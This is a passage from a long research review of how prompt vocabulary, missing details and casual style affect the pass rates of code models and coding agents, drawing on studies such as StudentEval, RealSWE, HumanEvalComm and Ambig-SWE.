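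Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, tested prompts closer to ordinary use. They described each of 165 Python tasks at four levels of quality, from a precise specification to a novice's request with missing details and contradictions. They then reworded every description in two ways, and experts checked that the meaning was unchanged. Ten models received all the versions. The table averages the results over eight broad categories of weakness.

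| Description | Working programs with a vulnerability |
|---|---|
| Precise | 18.6% |
| Precise, with synonyms and changed sentence forms | 19.2% |
| Precise, with the information reordered | 19.2% |
| Novice's request | 33.8% |

Rewording a precise description barely changed the average, while missing and contradictory information nearly doubled it. This is good evidence that ordinary rewording doesn't make code much less secure overall. The Sternfeld results are compatible with this, because rewording can make some code more secure and some less secure without changing the average much.

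Correctly spelled words that have nothing to do with the task may also affect security. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 normally wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time, but did so 27.2 percent of the time when told it was writing for an industrial control system based in Tibet. Lawfare objected that this is one very specific scenario and may be an especially bad one. With 250 programs for each version, a gap that large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time, and CrowdStrike tested 121 versions, so chance could explain one gap of this size. CrowdStrike's finding that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong significantly increased vulnerabilities is more convincing than the Tibet figure alone, although another language model judged which programs were vulnerable.

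## Word substitutions in prompts written by students

The edits in the experiments so far came mostly from researchers, dictionaries or other language models. Beginning programmers are a more natural source of variation, because they describe the same function in many ways, often without the standard technical terms. When a model gets a beginner's request wrong, the beginner may have used words the model handles badly or left out something the program needed. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which problem is more common by changing the words in one analysis and looking for missing information in another.

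The prompts came from *StudentEval*, an earlier project in which Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,749 prompts from 80 students at three US institutions. Each student had taken exactly one programming course and worked on eight of 48 short Python tasks. The screen showed the function's name, its parameters and at least three examples of inputs and outputs, but no description that the student could copy. The student wrote a description, OpenAI's Codex turned it into a program, and the system tested it. If the program failed, the student could edit the description or move on.

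*How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) reports on the wider experiment with 120 students. 24 percent of their descriptions succeeded, and the students eventually solved 57 percent of their tasks. One student complained that you "feel like you're articulating it well, but having it not work properly". When asked how the system worked, 46 students guessed that it looked for keywords, and some had emphasized programming terms for that reason.

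Some evidence supported their theory. Babe and colleagues found that StarCoderBase, an open model, did better on prompts that contained the words "return" or "list", and slightly worse on prompts that contained "array". But students who know the right terms may also describe the task better in other ways, which could explain these results.

### Replacing one term at a time

To test the words themselves, Lucchetti and colleagues changed them and left the rest of each prompt alone:

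1. Take each student's first and last prompt for each task, 953 prompts in all.
2. Mark every reference to 12 programming concepts, such as a list, a string (a piece of text) or returning a value. A script made a first pass, and two programming instructors corrected it by hand.
3. Choose 65 replacement terms that students had used themselves, some standard and some not.
4. Apply one replacement to every reference to that concept, keeping the tense, number and capital letters. "Convert the input into integers" becomes "Convert the input into whole numbers".
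5. Generate 200 programs from each prompt before and after the change, and compare the pass rates.

They used the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, and later added GPT-4o mini. Generating 200 programs per prompt largely solves the problem of run-to-run variation seen in the Copilot experiment. If a prompt passes half the time, its measured pass rate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, and averages over many prompts are much more precise.

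They then fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression for each concept, which has roughly this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + effect of replacement + adjustment for task + adjustment for prompt

Here p is the pass rate, and the adjustments allow for some tasks and prompts being harder than others. Replacing a term with "print" had an effect of −2.9 for the smaller Llama, which multiplies the odds of passing by about 0.055. This would lower a pass rate of 50 percent to about 5 percent, and a pass rate of 99 percent to about 84 percent.

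Most replacements had small effects. The table shows the average change in pass rate, in percentage points, among prompts that contained the original word.

| Original | Replacement | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| return | print | −19 | −21 | −48 |
| return | display | −11 | −8 | −20 |
| return | output | −3 | −2 | −2 |
| string | set of characters | −8 | −8 | −15 |
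| string | word | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| loop through | go through | −2 | −1 | −4 |
| input | value provided | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| print | return | +7 | +6 | +23 |

The largest losses came from replacements that changed the task. The tests check the value a function returns, so a model will fail if it follows a new description that asks it to print the value on the screen instead. GPT-4o mini may have lost the most because it followed the new instruction more consistently, and it probably also started with more correct programs.

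"Set" is a similar case. Students use it loosely for a list, but in Python a set is a separate type that discards duplicates and doesn't keep items in order. Replacing "list" with "set" lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 19 points and Llama's by 12. (The paper prints the same chart for both sizes of Llama.) Replacements that came closer to keeping the meaning, such as "go through" for "loop through", lowered scores by 4 points or less.

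### Whether the standard term helps

Lucchetti and colleagues report no statistically significant gain from replacing unconventional terms with standard ones. That is broadly true of the Llama models, but the paper's appendix contradicts it for GPT-4o mini. The main table lists four significant changes for that model, all losses. The appendix lists 22, and seven are gains, including those for "list", "return" and "typecast" (converting a value from one type to another).

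Some of these gains may be due to chance. With 65 replacements and three models, about ten results would be significant at the 5 percent level even if no replacement had any effect. The p-values are also probably too small, because the regression lets a replacement's effect vary between tasks but not between prompts for the same task.

On the other hand, the design makes gains hard to detect. Many prompts already used the standard term, so the replacement left them unchanged and pulled the average effect toward zero. The last row of the table avoids this by including only prompts that said "print". Replacing it with "return" helped all three models, but again the new word corrected the task.

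The experiment also replaced terms for only one concept at a time, but the typical prompt contained three technical terms. Correcting all of them together might help more. The experiment tested only vocabulary, so it can't show whether clearer sentences or a better order would have helped, although the word "style" in the paper's title might suggest that it covered both. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) later found similarly small effects of style on coding agents.

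### Counting the missing information

For the second analysis, four instructors listed the pieces of information, or "clues", that a good description of each task should contain. They did this for 33 tasks and then labeled 290 sequences of prompts, each showing one student's successive attempts at one task. For a function that totals a grocery bill, they listed eight clues:

1. The first input is a list.
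2. How the list is structured.
3. The second input is the sales tax.
4. Multiply each item's price by its quantity.
5. Add up the results.
6. Apply the sales tax.
7. Round to two decimal places.
8. Return the total.

One student's first description covered the arithmetic but not the rounding. For six eggs at 0.99 each, one milk at 1.49 and two loaves at 3.50 each, with 7 percent tax, a program that follows it gives 15.4401, but the test expects 15.44. The student then added an instruction to cut any longer result to two decimal places, and the new program passed. A human programmer given the first description might have left out the rounding too.

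The table compares pass rates for students' final prompts. The Codex rates come from the original experiment, while those for the newer models are averages from when Lucchetti and colleagues ran the same prompts again.

| Model | Every clue present | At least one clue missing |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 90% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 46% |

(An October 2024 version by Lucchetti and colleagues, which is still widely available, gives the Codex figures as 86 and 40 percent, from 303 sequences.)

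The Codex figures are probably too high, because students stopped as soon as a program passed. If a poor prompt worked once by luck, it became the final prompt and counted as a success. The newer models' results don't have this problem.

Some prompts succeeded with clues missing. The successful description of the grocery bill, for example, omits that the function should return the total. The researchers inspected these successes and found that an informative function or parameter name had often supplied the missing information. In other cases the student had written the expected answers into the prompt.

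### Students who kept rewording

Another student worked on the grocery bill and gave up after four attempts. In the first description, the student mistook the quantity and price of each item for a price and a tax. The second changed "tax" to "taxes", and the third added that these were the last two parts of the list. The student didn't say to multiply price by quantity until the fourth description, and never mentioned rounding.

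Lucchetti and colleagues looked for this pattern by grouping prompts by the test outputs of the resulting programs. A student was in a cycle if their program produced the same set of wrong outputs as an earlier attempt. Students who entered a cycle eventually solved the task 30 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for those who didn't. In cycles of more than three steps, the rate fell to 14 percent.

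Nine in ten edits within cycles were made to prompts with missing clues, but two thirds of the edits only reworded existing clues or changed their level of detail. Of the 44 students' sequences that escaped a cycle, 20 did so by adding detail to an existing clue, 13 by adding a new clue and 7 by a trivial edit.

Cycles are linked to failure partly by definition, since a student has to fail repeatedly to be in one. Harder tasks also produce more failures of every kind. But the edits suggest that many students were trying to fix the wrong thing. In the wider experiment, Nguyen and colleagues counted 340 abandoned tasks, and in 70 of these Codex had kept writing the same code after the student edited the prompt.

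The paper's conclusion that rewording existing clues "hardly helps" is too strong. Of the steps that led to a passing program, 43 percent added no new clue: 28 percent added detail to an existing clue, 11 percent were trivial rewrites and 4 percent removed detail. This is the share of successes that came from such edits, but the paper treats it as showing that the edits succeed less than half the time. Their success rate also depends on how many of them failed. A more useful figure is that when a prompt had fewer than half its clues, changing the level of detail led to success only 10 percent of the time.

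Some of the trivial rewrites probably worked by luck. Nguyen and colleagues found 107 cases in which students resubmitted a prompt unchanged, and eight attempts in which this produced a correct program.

It is hard to tell from a single case whether rewording or chance changed the generated code. In one sorting task, the function had to list physicists by graduation year. One student asked Codex to "return just the names in order of what year they graduated", and it sorted the names alphabetically. The student's final prompt had a comma after "names", and Codex sorted by year. The comma makes the sentence slightly clearer, but Codex's output was partly random, so the original prompt might also have worked on a second try.

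In another failure, the prompt contained every clue, but the word "planet" was ambiguous. The student wrote "If the key is a planet", and the function's input was called `planets`. Codex checked whether each key was in `planets`, which is true of every key, including those that aren't planets. A human programmer would probably have understood "planet" in its ordinary sense.

### An experiment and a correlation

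The two analyses provide different kinds of evidence. The researchers changed the vocabulary themselves, so a difference in pass rate comes from the new word or from chance. They didn't add or remove clues, so other differences between students or tasks could affect that comparison. Students who included every clue may also have written more clearly or had easier tasks. For example, one task has only two clues, so it is easier to include them all than in the grocery bill task.

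The instructors also wrote the clue lists partly by reading successful prompts. Details that successful prompts often mentioned were therefore more likely to become clues, which would strengthen the link between clues and success.

The two categories also overlap. The choice between "print" and "return" counts as vocabulary in the first analysis, but "return not print" is on the list of clues for one task. Listing it there is reasonable because the choice affects what the program must do. The largest effect in the vocabulary experiment is therefore also evidence that information matters.

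A fairer comparison would add the missing clue to failed prompts, delete one clue from successful ones, and generate 200 programs from each version. Akli and colleagues came close to this with their edits to HumanEval. Removing a condition hurt performance more than making the wording vaguer, but the gap was much smaller than the students' prompts suggest.

The students seem to have had more trouble deciding what to include in their prompts than finding the right words. When two experienced instructors read the failed prompts in StudentEval, Babe and colleagues removed only 11 percent because the student seemed to have misunderstood the task. In the rest, the student had apparently grasped the pattern in the examples but hadn't described all of it. These beginners, from three selective US institutions, may not be typical, and experienced programmers probably know better which details to include.

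Babe and colleagues did not ask human programmers to write code from these prompts, so their study can't show whether people would have handled the unusual terms or the gaps better. Relying only on their own judgment, they considered some prompts relatively clear to a human reader even though StarCoderBase generated several different functions from them, seven in one case.

These models are all old now, since Codex dates from 2021 and the Llama and GPT-4o models from 2024. GPT-4o passed 46 percent of the time when a clue was missing, about three times the rate of either Llama model, so stronger models may be better at filling gaps. Current models might well round a grocery bill to the nearest cent without being told, but even a better model can't reliably guess an arbitrary rule, such as how a function should treat a score of exactly 80.

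## Coding agents given formal and casual versions of the same task

Developers also leave out many details when they write to coding agents. Kim and colleagues examined 718 requests that open-source developers had typed to agents such as Claude Code. Of these, 88 percent contained only the problem, or the problem and an extra such as a link or a date, and 87 percent were casual in tone. The tasks researchers usually use to test agents are more detailed and formal. In SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro (a harder collection from larger repositories), only 7 percent of the descriptions give so little information, and 94 percent are formal.

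Either difference could make benchmark scores a poor guide to real use. Kim and colleagues built RealSWE, a set of 381 repository tasks that each come in many versions, to vary information and style independently.

The requests came from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of real sessions with coding agents in public repositories. The developers in it chose to install a tool that logs their sessions, so they are early adopters and may not be typical. Kim and colleagues kept only the first request of each session, and only if it asked for new code or for debugging. They then removed requests written by agents and other tools, which made up more than half of the remaining 1,589.

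Looking only at first requests makes developers seem vaguer than they are over a whole session. Baumann and colleagues found that developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 percent of prompts, and any of those messages may supply a missing detail. The 718 bare requests also weren't always short. They averaged 1,427 characters, presumably because some developers pasted in long error messages.

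### From a GitHub issue to a casual request

Kim and colleagues sorted the content of each request into fields based on GitHub's templates for reporting issues. The table shows how often each field appeared.

| Field | Real requests | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Bug fixes** | | |
| Problem (what goes wrong) | 99.8% | 100% |
| Desired behavior | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Steps to reproduce the bug | 8.9% | 66.9% |
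| Environment, such as software versions | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Additional information | 26.9% | 47.8% |
| **Feature requests** | | |
| Problem (the feature wanted) | 99.7% | 100% |
| Motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| Additional information | 29.6% | 53.4% |

They then made the different versions of the benchmark tasks:

1. GPT-5.4 classified each task as a bug fix or a feature request. Two tasks were neither, and the researchers dropped them.
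2. The model removed leftover template headings and assigned every line to a field without rewriting it.
3. The researchers kept the 302 tasks that contained every field. They added 101 bug reports that lacked only the environment details, which they copied from the container (the sealed software environment) in which the agent would work.
4. GPT-5.4 rewrote each field in the most common style of the real requests, which was casual, imperative and confident, and avoided the first person. It had to leave code, error messages, file paths and version numbers unchanged.
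5. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, checked all 403 tasks. The researchers removed 22 with badly sorted fields, which left 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests.

Two people also checked 100 samples from each stage. They judged that 99 of the 100 rewritten tasks kept all the information and that the other had only a minor change. This is a better result than ReCode's, but in both studies the judges only compared texts and didn't try to solve the tasks.

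Because the study found no effect of style, it matters just as much whether the style changed enough. When the two people compared versions without knowing which was which, they chose the rewritten one as more casual 82 percent of the time and as closer to a command 97 percent of the time. Some rewritten versions are still quite tidy, such as "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command", which a developer might well type but which would also suit a formal issue. The instructions to GPT-5.4 didn't ask for typing errors or broken sentences, so the experiment tests tone and sentence form but not those errors.

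### Realistic requests and casual ones

Kim and colleagues tested seven models: DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro and V2.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3. Each used mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model run shell commands in a copy of the repository and shows it the output. Each model attempted every version three times, with up to 100 steps per attempt. An attempt succeeded if the repository passed the benchmark's tests afterward.

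In the main experiment, each task had one realistic version, written in a casual style. About three quarters of these versions contained only the problem, and the rest included additional information. All seven models solved fewer tasks with the realistic versions than with the original descriptions. The drop ranged from 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points and averaged 6.4. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model, went from solving 53.9 percent of tasks to 45.9 percent. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, though it led Qwen3.7 Plus by only half a percentage point.

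Those versions changed style and information together. To isolate style, the researchers gave the two DeepSeek and two MiMo models casual versions that kept every field. None of the eight comparisons (four models on two types of task) showed a significant change. The table gives the average changes in percentage points.

| Version compared with the original | Models | Bug fixes | Feature requests |
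|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, with realistic information | All seven | −9.1 | −3.7 |
| Casual, with realistic information | The four in the style test | −9.8 | −4.5 |
| Casual, with all the information | The four in the style test | 0.0 | −1.8 |

For bug fixes, style accounts for none of the average loss. Its effect on feature requests is less clear. Style alone was associated with a loss of 1.8 points, two fifths of the total loss for the same models, but this may be due to chance.

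*Saving SWE-Bench*, by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, also turned existing benchmark tasks into requests like those developers write. As Kim and colleagues point out, its edits changed several properties of a task at once, so a difference in results can't be attributed specifically to style or to content. Kim and colleagues' own realistic versions have the same limitation, which is why the separate style test is useful.

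### The field that mattered most

Kim and colleagues started with the full casual versions and removed one field at a time. The table gives the average share of bug-fix tasks that the four models solved.

| Description | Solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 56.3% |
| Casual, all fields | 56.3% |
| Without additional information | 54.5% |
| Also without environment details | 55.1% |
| Also without steps to reproduce the bug | 54.4% |
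| Also without the desired behavior (problem only) | 46.4% |

Removing the first three fields lowered scores by 1.8 points in total, with no significant loss for any model at any step. Removing the desired behavior lowered scores by another 8.0 points, and the loss was significant for all four models. The order of removal doesn't seem to explain the larger drop. The researchers tested the two DeepSeek models with and without the desired behavior alongside five different sets of other fields, and including it raised scores in all ten comparisons, significantly in seven.

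Part of the loss may come from how Kim and colleagues prepared the SWE-bench Pro tasks, which make up at least 45 percent of the set. These tasks come with a separate list of requirements that specifies the behavior the tests will check. They merged this list into the description before sorting the content into fields, and in bug reports, much of it presumably went under desired behavior. Deleting that field would then remove some of the requirements the tests check, so even a careful human programmer could fail.

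The researchers attribute the smaller loss on feature requests to the problem field, which already says what the new feature should do, so even the barest version keeps that information. This explanation seems right. Leaving out the motivation lowered performance by 3.4 points on average, but only DeepSeek V4 Flash had a significant loss, of 7.1 points. The average effect is uncertain because its confidence interval just excludes zero and a separate significance test gives p = 0.076. The abstract's claim that motivation "significantly affects performance" is therefore too strong.

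### What an agent can find in the repository

A model that writes a single function from a docstring has little other information about the task. An agent can search the repository for the relevant code, read the documentation and existing tests, and run the program to see what fails. It can therefore do without some of the information in a detailed issue. For example, it is already working in the container that the environment details describe, and it can often write its own script to reproduce a bug.

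The desired behavior is harder to infer, because it may depend on a choice nobody has written down. One realistic request for Sphinx, a documentation tool, asks the agent to fix a "duplicate-term error caused by different casing" in a glossary. The error message gives a file and line number, so the agent knows where to start. But the request doesn't say whether terms that differ only in capitalization should become separate entries or share one. The existing code shows only the current behavior, which the developer wants to change.

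Six of the seven models took more steps with the realistic requests, which contained less information. The increase averaged about 2 percent, and the extra steps didn't make up for the missing details.

Stronger models can infer much of a task from a vague opening request. In *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user opened with a brief request and revealed the rest gradually. Some models' first plans covered more than 80 percent of the full task's goals. However, a language model scored these plans, perhaps generously, and a model can include a goal in its plan but still write faulty code for it.

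Wording may also affect whether an agent looks for missing information. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) tested an ambiguous task whose requirements were in a repository file. With the ordinary prompt, the agent passed the hidden tests in all five runs. With instructions that encouraged it to stop early, it didn't consult the file and failed three of five runs. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 17 percent of the time, so the result is only suggestive. The change was also an added instruction, not a rewording. On better-specified tasks, repeating the task description word for word left costs about the same.

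An agent that relies on the repository may cope well with a reworded request but still be sensitive to how the surrounding code is written. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* kept the request the same and rewrote the repository's code without changing its behavior. The share of tasks solved fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the drop was significant for 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark. The models included Claude Opus 4.5.

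### How large an effect of style the study could have missed

For the significance tests, Kim and colleagues counted a task as solved if at least two of its three runs succeeded, then compared the number of tasks that improved with the number that got worse. Because there were eight comparisons, the smallest p-value had to be below 0.00625 to count as significant. If no tasks had improved, at least nine would have had to get worse to meet that threshold, a loss of nearly 5 percentage points. If ten had improved, 28 would have had to get worse, a net loss of about 9 points.

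The study could therefore easily have missed an effect of 2 or 3 points in a single model. Bjarnason and colleagues estimated that detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine runs, even on a benchmark with more tasks. The confidence intervals are also wide enough to include effects of this size. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the interval for the effect of casual style runs from a loss of 4.3 points to a gain of 1.1 on bug fixes, and from a loss of 8.8 to a gain of 3.6 on feature requests.

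MiMo V2.5 came closest to a significant result, with a loss of 3.9 points on feature requests. Its p-value was 0.35 after correction for eight comparisons, or about 0.044 before. Eight independent comparisons would produce at least one result that extreme by chance about 30 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence of a real loss.

Averaging the four models gives a steadier estimate, but Kim and colleagues don't report a confidence interval for the average effect of style. For the average effect of motivation, measured with the same models and feature requests, their interval is 8 points wide. If the interval for style is similar, the average of −1.8 is compatible with both no effect and a loss of 5 points or more. The evidence is better for bug fixes, where a casual tone almost certainly does much less harm than leaving out the desired behavior.

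An average near zero could also hide flips in opposite directions, as it did on LiveCodeBench. Kim and colleagues don't say how many tasks flipped, but the confidence intervals allow a rough estimate, because flips widen an interval even when they cancel out. If tasks flipped independently, DeepSeek V4 Pro's intervals correspond to about 7 flips among the 192 bug fixes and 36 among the 189 feature requests. The estimate of 36 may be too high, because tasks from the same repository may flip together, which would also widen the interval.

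Some of those flips would have happened without any change of style. Yang and colleagues compared a second pair of identical runs, using a different model from the first pair, and 12.7 percent of the web development tasks flipped. Kim and colleagues already have three runs of every original description, so they could measure how often those runs disagree and subtract that rate from the rate of flips between styles.

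A much larger observational study also suggests that style has a small effect on average. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, tried to predict whether an agent using Qwen3-Coder would solve each of 45,769 tasks in at least one attempt. Features of the repository and of the correct code change gave an AUC of 0.861. Adding 27 measures of the request's language, such as average clause length and pronouns per sentence, raised it only to 0.863. But they compared different tasks rather than different wordings of the same task, so the result doesn't establish what effect rewording would have.

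Language seemed to matter more for tasks of average predicted difficulty. A language measure was among the five features that most affected the prediction for 70 percent of these tasks, compared with 7 percent of the hardest tasks. This may partly reflect how Al-Haque and Johnson chose the average tasks. A task has an average prediction when its other features have little effect or offset each other, so small influences rank higher.

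### Stronger models and other kinds of wording

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the leading systems of the time, such as GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, which are much stronger than the models they did test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which introduces a cleaned-up successor to SWE-bench Pro, reports that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved between 95.6 and 97.7 percent of its 642 tasks, depending on the agent program. These scores aren't directly comparable with RealSWE's because the tasks differ. A casual tone probably does little harm to a model that solves nearly every fully described task, but the model could still guess wrong when a request omits the desired behavior.

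*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested how wording affected whether Claude Opus 5 followed a side instruction, not whether it succeeded at the main task. Many projects include a file of standing instructions that an agent reads at the start of each session. In 86 repository tasks, the researchers added a rule to the end of this file telling the agent to put the comment `# @tracked` below the first line of every Python function it added or changed. They wrote the rule in four ways and ran each version three times. The table shows the share of sessions in which every such function had the comment.

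| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 78.0% | 71.6% |
| Command with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% |
| "If you add or modify a Python function, add the comment…" | 64.2% | 35.6% |
| "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment…" | 70.7% | 17.3% |

The results differed by 14 points for Opus 5 and 54 for Sonnet 5 across the command, the "if" version and the "never" version, although all three require the same thing. For Opus 5, only the "if" version did significantly worse than the direct command. Two open models almost always ignored the rule in most wordings, and neither followed it more than 21 percent of the time in any wording. Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one rule, with one sentence for each type of wording, so the results may not apply to conditional or negative instructions in general.

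These effects are much larger than any in the RealSWE style test, possibly because the agent gets no reminder of the rule. If it misunderstands a bug report, the program may still crash when it runs the code, but leaving out a comment doesn't change how the code runs, so the agent's only cue is the one sentence in the instruction file.

RealSWE also doesn't cover every style a developer might use. Its casual versions favored confident commands, while only about half of the real requests were commands. *Lost in the Request* (2026) tested a wider range of styles on assistants that search email and use office tools. Casual phrasing had no significant effect on any of its three benchmarks, but indirect phrasing lowered scores on all three, by 3.2, 10.7 and 22.4 points. Those tasks are very different from bug fixing, and an assistant that handles email can't run a test suite to check its work.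 Still, a developer who hints at a problem without asking for a fix may get worse results than RealSWE's results for direct requests suggest.

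## Descriptions that lose information, and whether the reader asks

When a bug report omits the desired behavior, a coding agent can search the repository, but a human developer can also ask the person who wrote the report. Several papers treat this as a basic difference between developers and models, although they test only the models.

*When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) studied three defects that changing a few words can introduce. One of its tasks, from MBPP, illustrates all three.

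| Version | Description | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "get the n smallest items from a dataset" | None |
| Ambiguous | "select the smallest of a data group" | Could mean one item or several |
| Incomplete | "get items from a dataset" | Doesn't say which items, or how many |
| Contradictory | "get the n smallest items from a dataset, but return one item only" | Asks for n items and for one |

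The categories overlap, since the ambiguous version has also lost the number n.

GPT-4 rewrote the HumanEval and MBPP descriptions in these three ways. Five researchers reviewed the results and judged that 85 percent looked natural and 93 percent had the intended defect. The team corrected the rest by hand. Seven models, all now old, then wrote programs with greedy decoding. They were GPT-4 and a smaller and a larger version each of CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5. The table shows their average pass@1.

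| Description | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.7% | 42.1% |
| Incomplete | 45.5% | 24.3% |
| Ambiguous | 40.4% | 25.6% |
| Contradictory | 6.6% | 17.0% |

The paper's summary lists losses of 20 to 40 percent, which understates the effect of contradictions. Contradictions lowered HumanEval scores by 61 points on average, and by 77.5 points for the larger Qwen model.

Many of the contradictory descriptions, however, are clear requests for a different program. One HumanEval task is to swap upper and lower case. Its "contradictory" version asks for lowercase letters to become capitals and for capitals to stay as they are. These instructions are consistent, but a model or human programmer who follows them will fail the original tests.

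In the samples Larbi and colleagues print, the ambiguous versions of HumanEval tasks lack the function's name and the worked examples as well as the precise wording. This may be why the loss is 27 points here, but was only 7 points on the same benchmark when Akli and colleagues made the wording vaguer.

### Noticing a defect and coping with it

A failed test shows that the model wrote the wrong program, but not whether it noticed a problem with the description. A reader can work out the right meaning without realizing that there was another. A reader can also confidently choose the wrong meaning, as sometimes happens with an ambiguous pronoun, or notice that information is missing but be unable to infer it. We would expect the reader to ask a question only in the last case.

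Larbi and colleagues separately tested whether models notice defects by asking each one to label 300 original and 300 defective descriptions as clear or unclear. They scored the labels with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect labels. Scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.47. If a model mislabels clear and unclear descriptions equally often, a score of 0.47 means it is right a little under three quarters of the time. The models were worse at identifying ambiguity than the other two defects.

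The paper concludes that models, "unlike humans", can't react to poor requirements, but no human took the labeling test. The five reviewers recognized the defects in most descriptions, but they already knew which defect to look for.

### Models that may ask

For *HumanEvalComm* (Wu and Fard, 2024), a software engineer edited the HumanEval descriptions by hand to produce 762 versions that were ambiguous, inconsistent, incomplete, or a combination of two of these. A second engineer reviewed the edits. The prompt told the model either to write code or to ask clarifying questions. If the model asked, GPT-3.5, which could see the original description, answered, and the model then wrote its program.

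Wu and Fard tested five models on the edited descriptions and counted any reply without code as a question. The models replied this way to between 5 and 38 percent of the descriptions. Wu and Fard also built a system called Okanagan, in which GPT-3.5 writes a program, looks for questions to ask about the description, and revises the program after reading the answers. The table compares Okanagan with GPT-3.5 alone, which passed 65.6 percent of the tasks when given the original descriptions.

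| Defect | GPT-3.5 asked | GPT-3.5 passed | Okanagan asked | Okanagan passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 5.8% | 33.8% | 65.6% | 44.8% |
| Inconsistent | 5.8% | 53.3% | 55.2% | 57.1% |
| Incomplete | 31.7% | 28.0% | 93.2% | 36.7% |
| All, including combinations | 14.2% | 31.3% | 72.7% | 39.6% |

Asking five times as often recovered about 8 of the 34 points that GPT-3.5 had lost. Wu and Fard didn't test a version of Okanagan that revised its first program without any answers, so some of that gain may come from the revision itself.

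GPT-3.5's answers were part of the problem, since six graduate students who checked a sample judged that only 31.5 percent of its replies to Okanagan supplied the missing information. With the four other models, GPT-3.5 supplied the missing information in 33 to 41 percent of the sampled cases where they had asked nothing, so the pass rates of those models don't measure how much their own questions helped.

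Okanagan also asked questions when the description was missing nothing. It passed only 27 percent of the original tasks, largely because the scoring counted an unnecessary question as a failure. A system that questions everything will catch most defects, so catching them doesn't show that it can tell a defective description from a sound one.

Models don't always need to ask. In the inconsistent descriptions, the worked examples were usually wrong and the sentence was right, so a model that followed the sentence could pass the tests without asking. Wu and Fard also found it very difficult to write descriptions that were merely ambiguous, because the examples and the function's first line often made the meaning clear. They had to add incorrect alternatives, such as "sort the array (descendingly or ascendingly)".

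### Questions about repository tasks

A model working in a repository has more places to look before asking the user. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, keeping the technical terms but removing much of the detail. A second copy of GPT-4o played the user. It could see the full issue, answered questions using only the information it had, and said when it didn't have the answer.

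To test whether the agent noticed missing information, the researchers gave it either the full or the shortened issue and recorded whether it asked anything in its first three turns. Of the three prompts they tried, the mildest said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest said asking was critical to success.

| Model | Asked about short / full issues, mild prompt | Asked about short / full issues, strong prompt |
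|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 90% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 34% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% / 30% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 separated the two kinds of issue fairly well. Llama asked about both at nearly the same rate, so whether it asked depended little on what was missing. The models almost never asked questions without an invitation to do so, and the wording of the invitation also had a large effect. DeepSeek-V2 asked fewer questions when given more encouragement.

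Even the good results may be partly due to appearance, since an agent could tell a shortened issue from a full one by how it looks, whether or not it can say what is missing. The three-turn limit, by contrast, understates how often agents ask, because an agent that read the code first and asked later would count as not asking.

In another experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask questions. Every model's score then rose significantly, to between 54 percent (Llama) and 89 percent (Claude Sonnet 4) of its score with the full issue. The share of the loss that asking recovered must be lower than these figures, because the agents solved some shortened issues without asking. The figures are sometimes misread as that share, including in one of the paper's own summaries. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, a detail the full issue may not contain. DeepSeek-V2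 solved 13.2 percent of the issues when it obtained this detail and 4.6 percent when it didn't.

The Claude Sonnet models tended to explore the code first, then ask about behavior they couldn't determine from it. Qwen asked roughly 50 percent more questions than Claude Sonnet 4 but got a similar amount of information, and some of its questions were about details it could have looked up.

In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) tried to make an agent ask questions only when it needed to. They also used a simulated user and a version of SWE-bench Verified with information removed. One agent explored the repository and wrote the code, while another monitored its progress for signs of missing information. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

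| Set-up | Solved |
|---|---|
| Information removed, no questions | 54.8% |
| One agent, told to check for gaps at each turn | 61.2% |
| Separate agent watching for gaps | 69.4% |
| Full issue | 70.8% |

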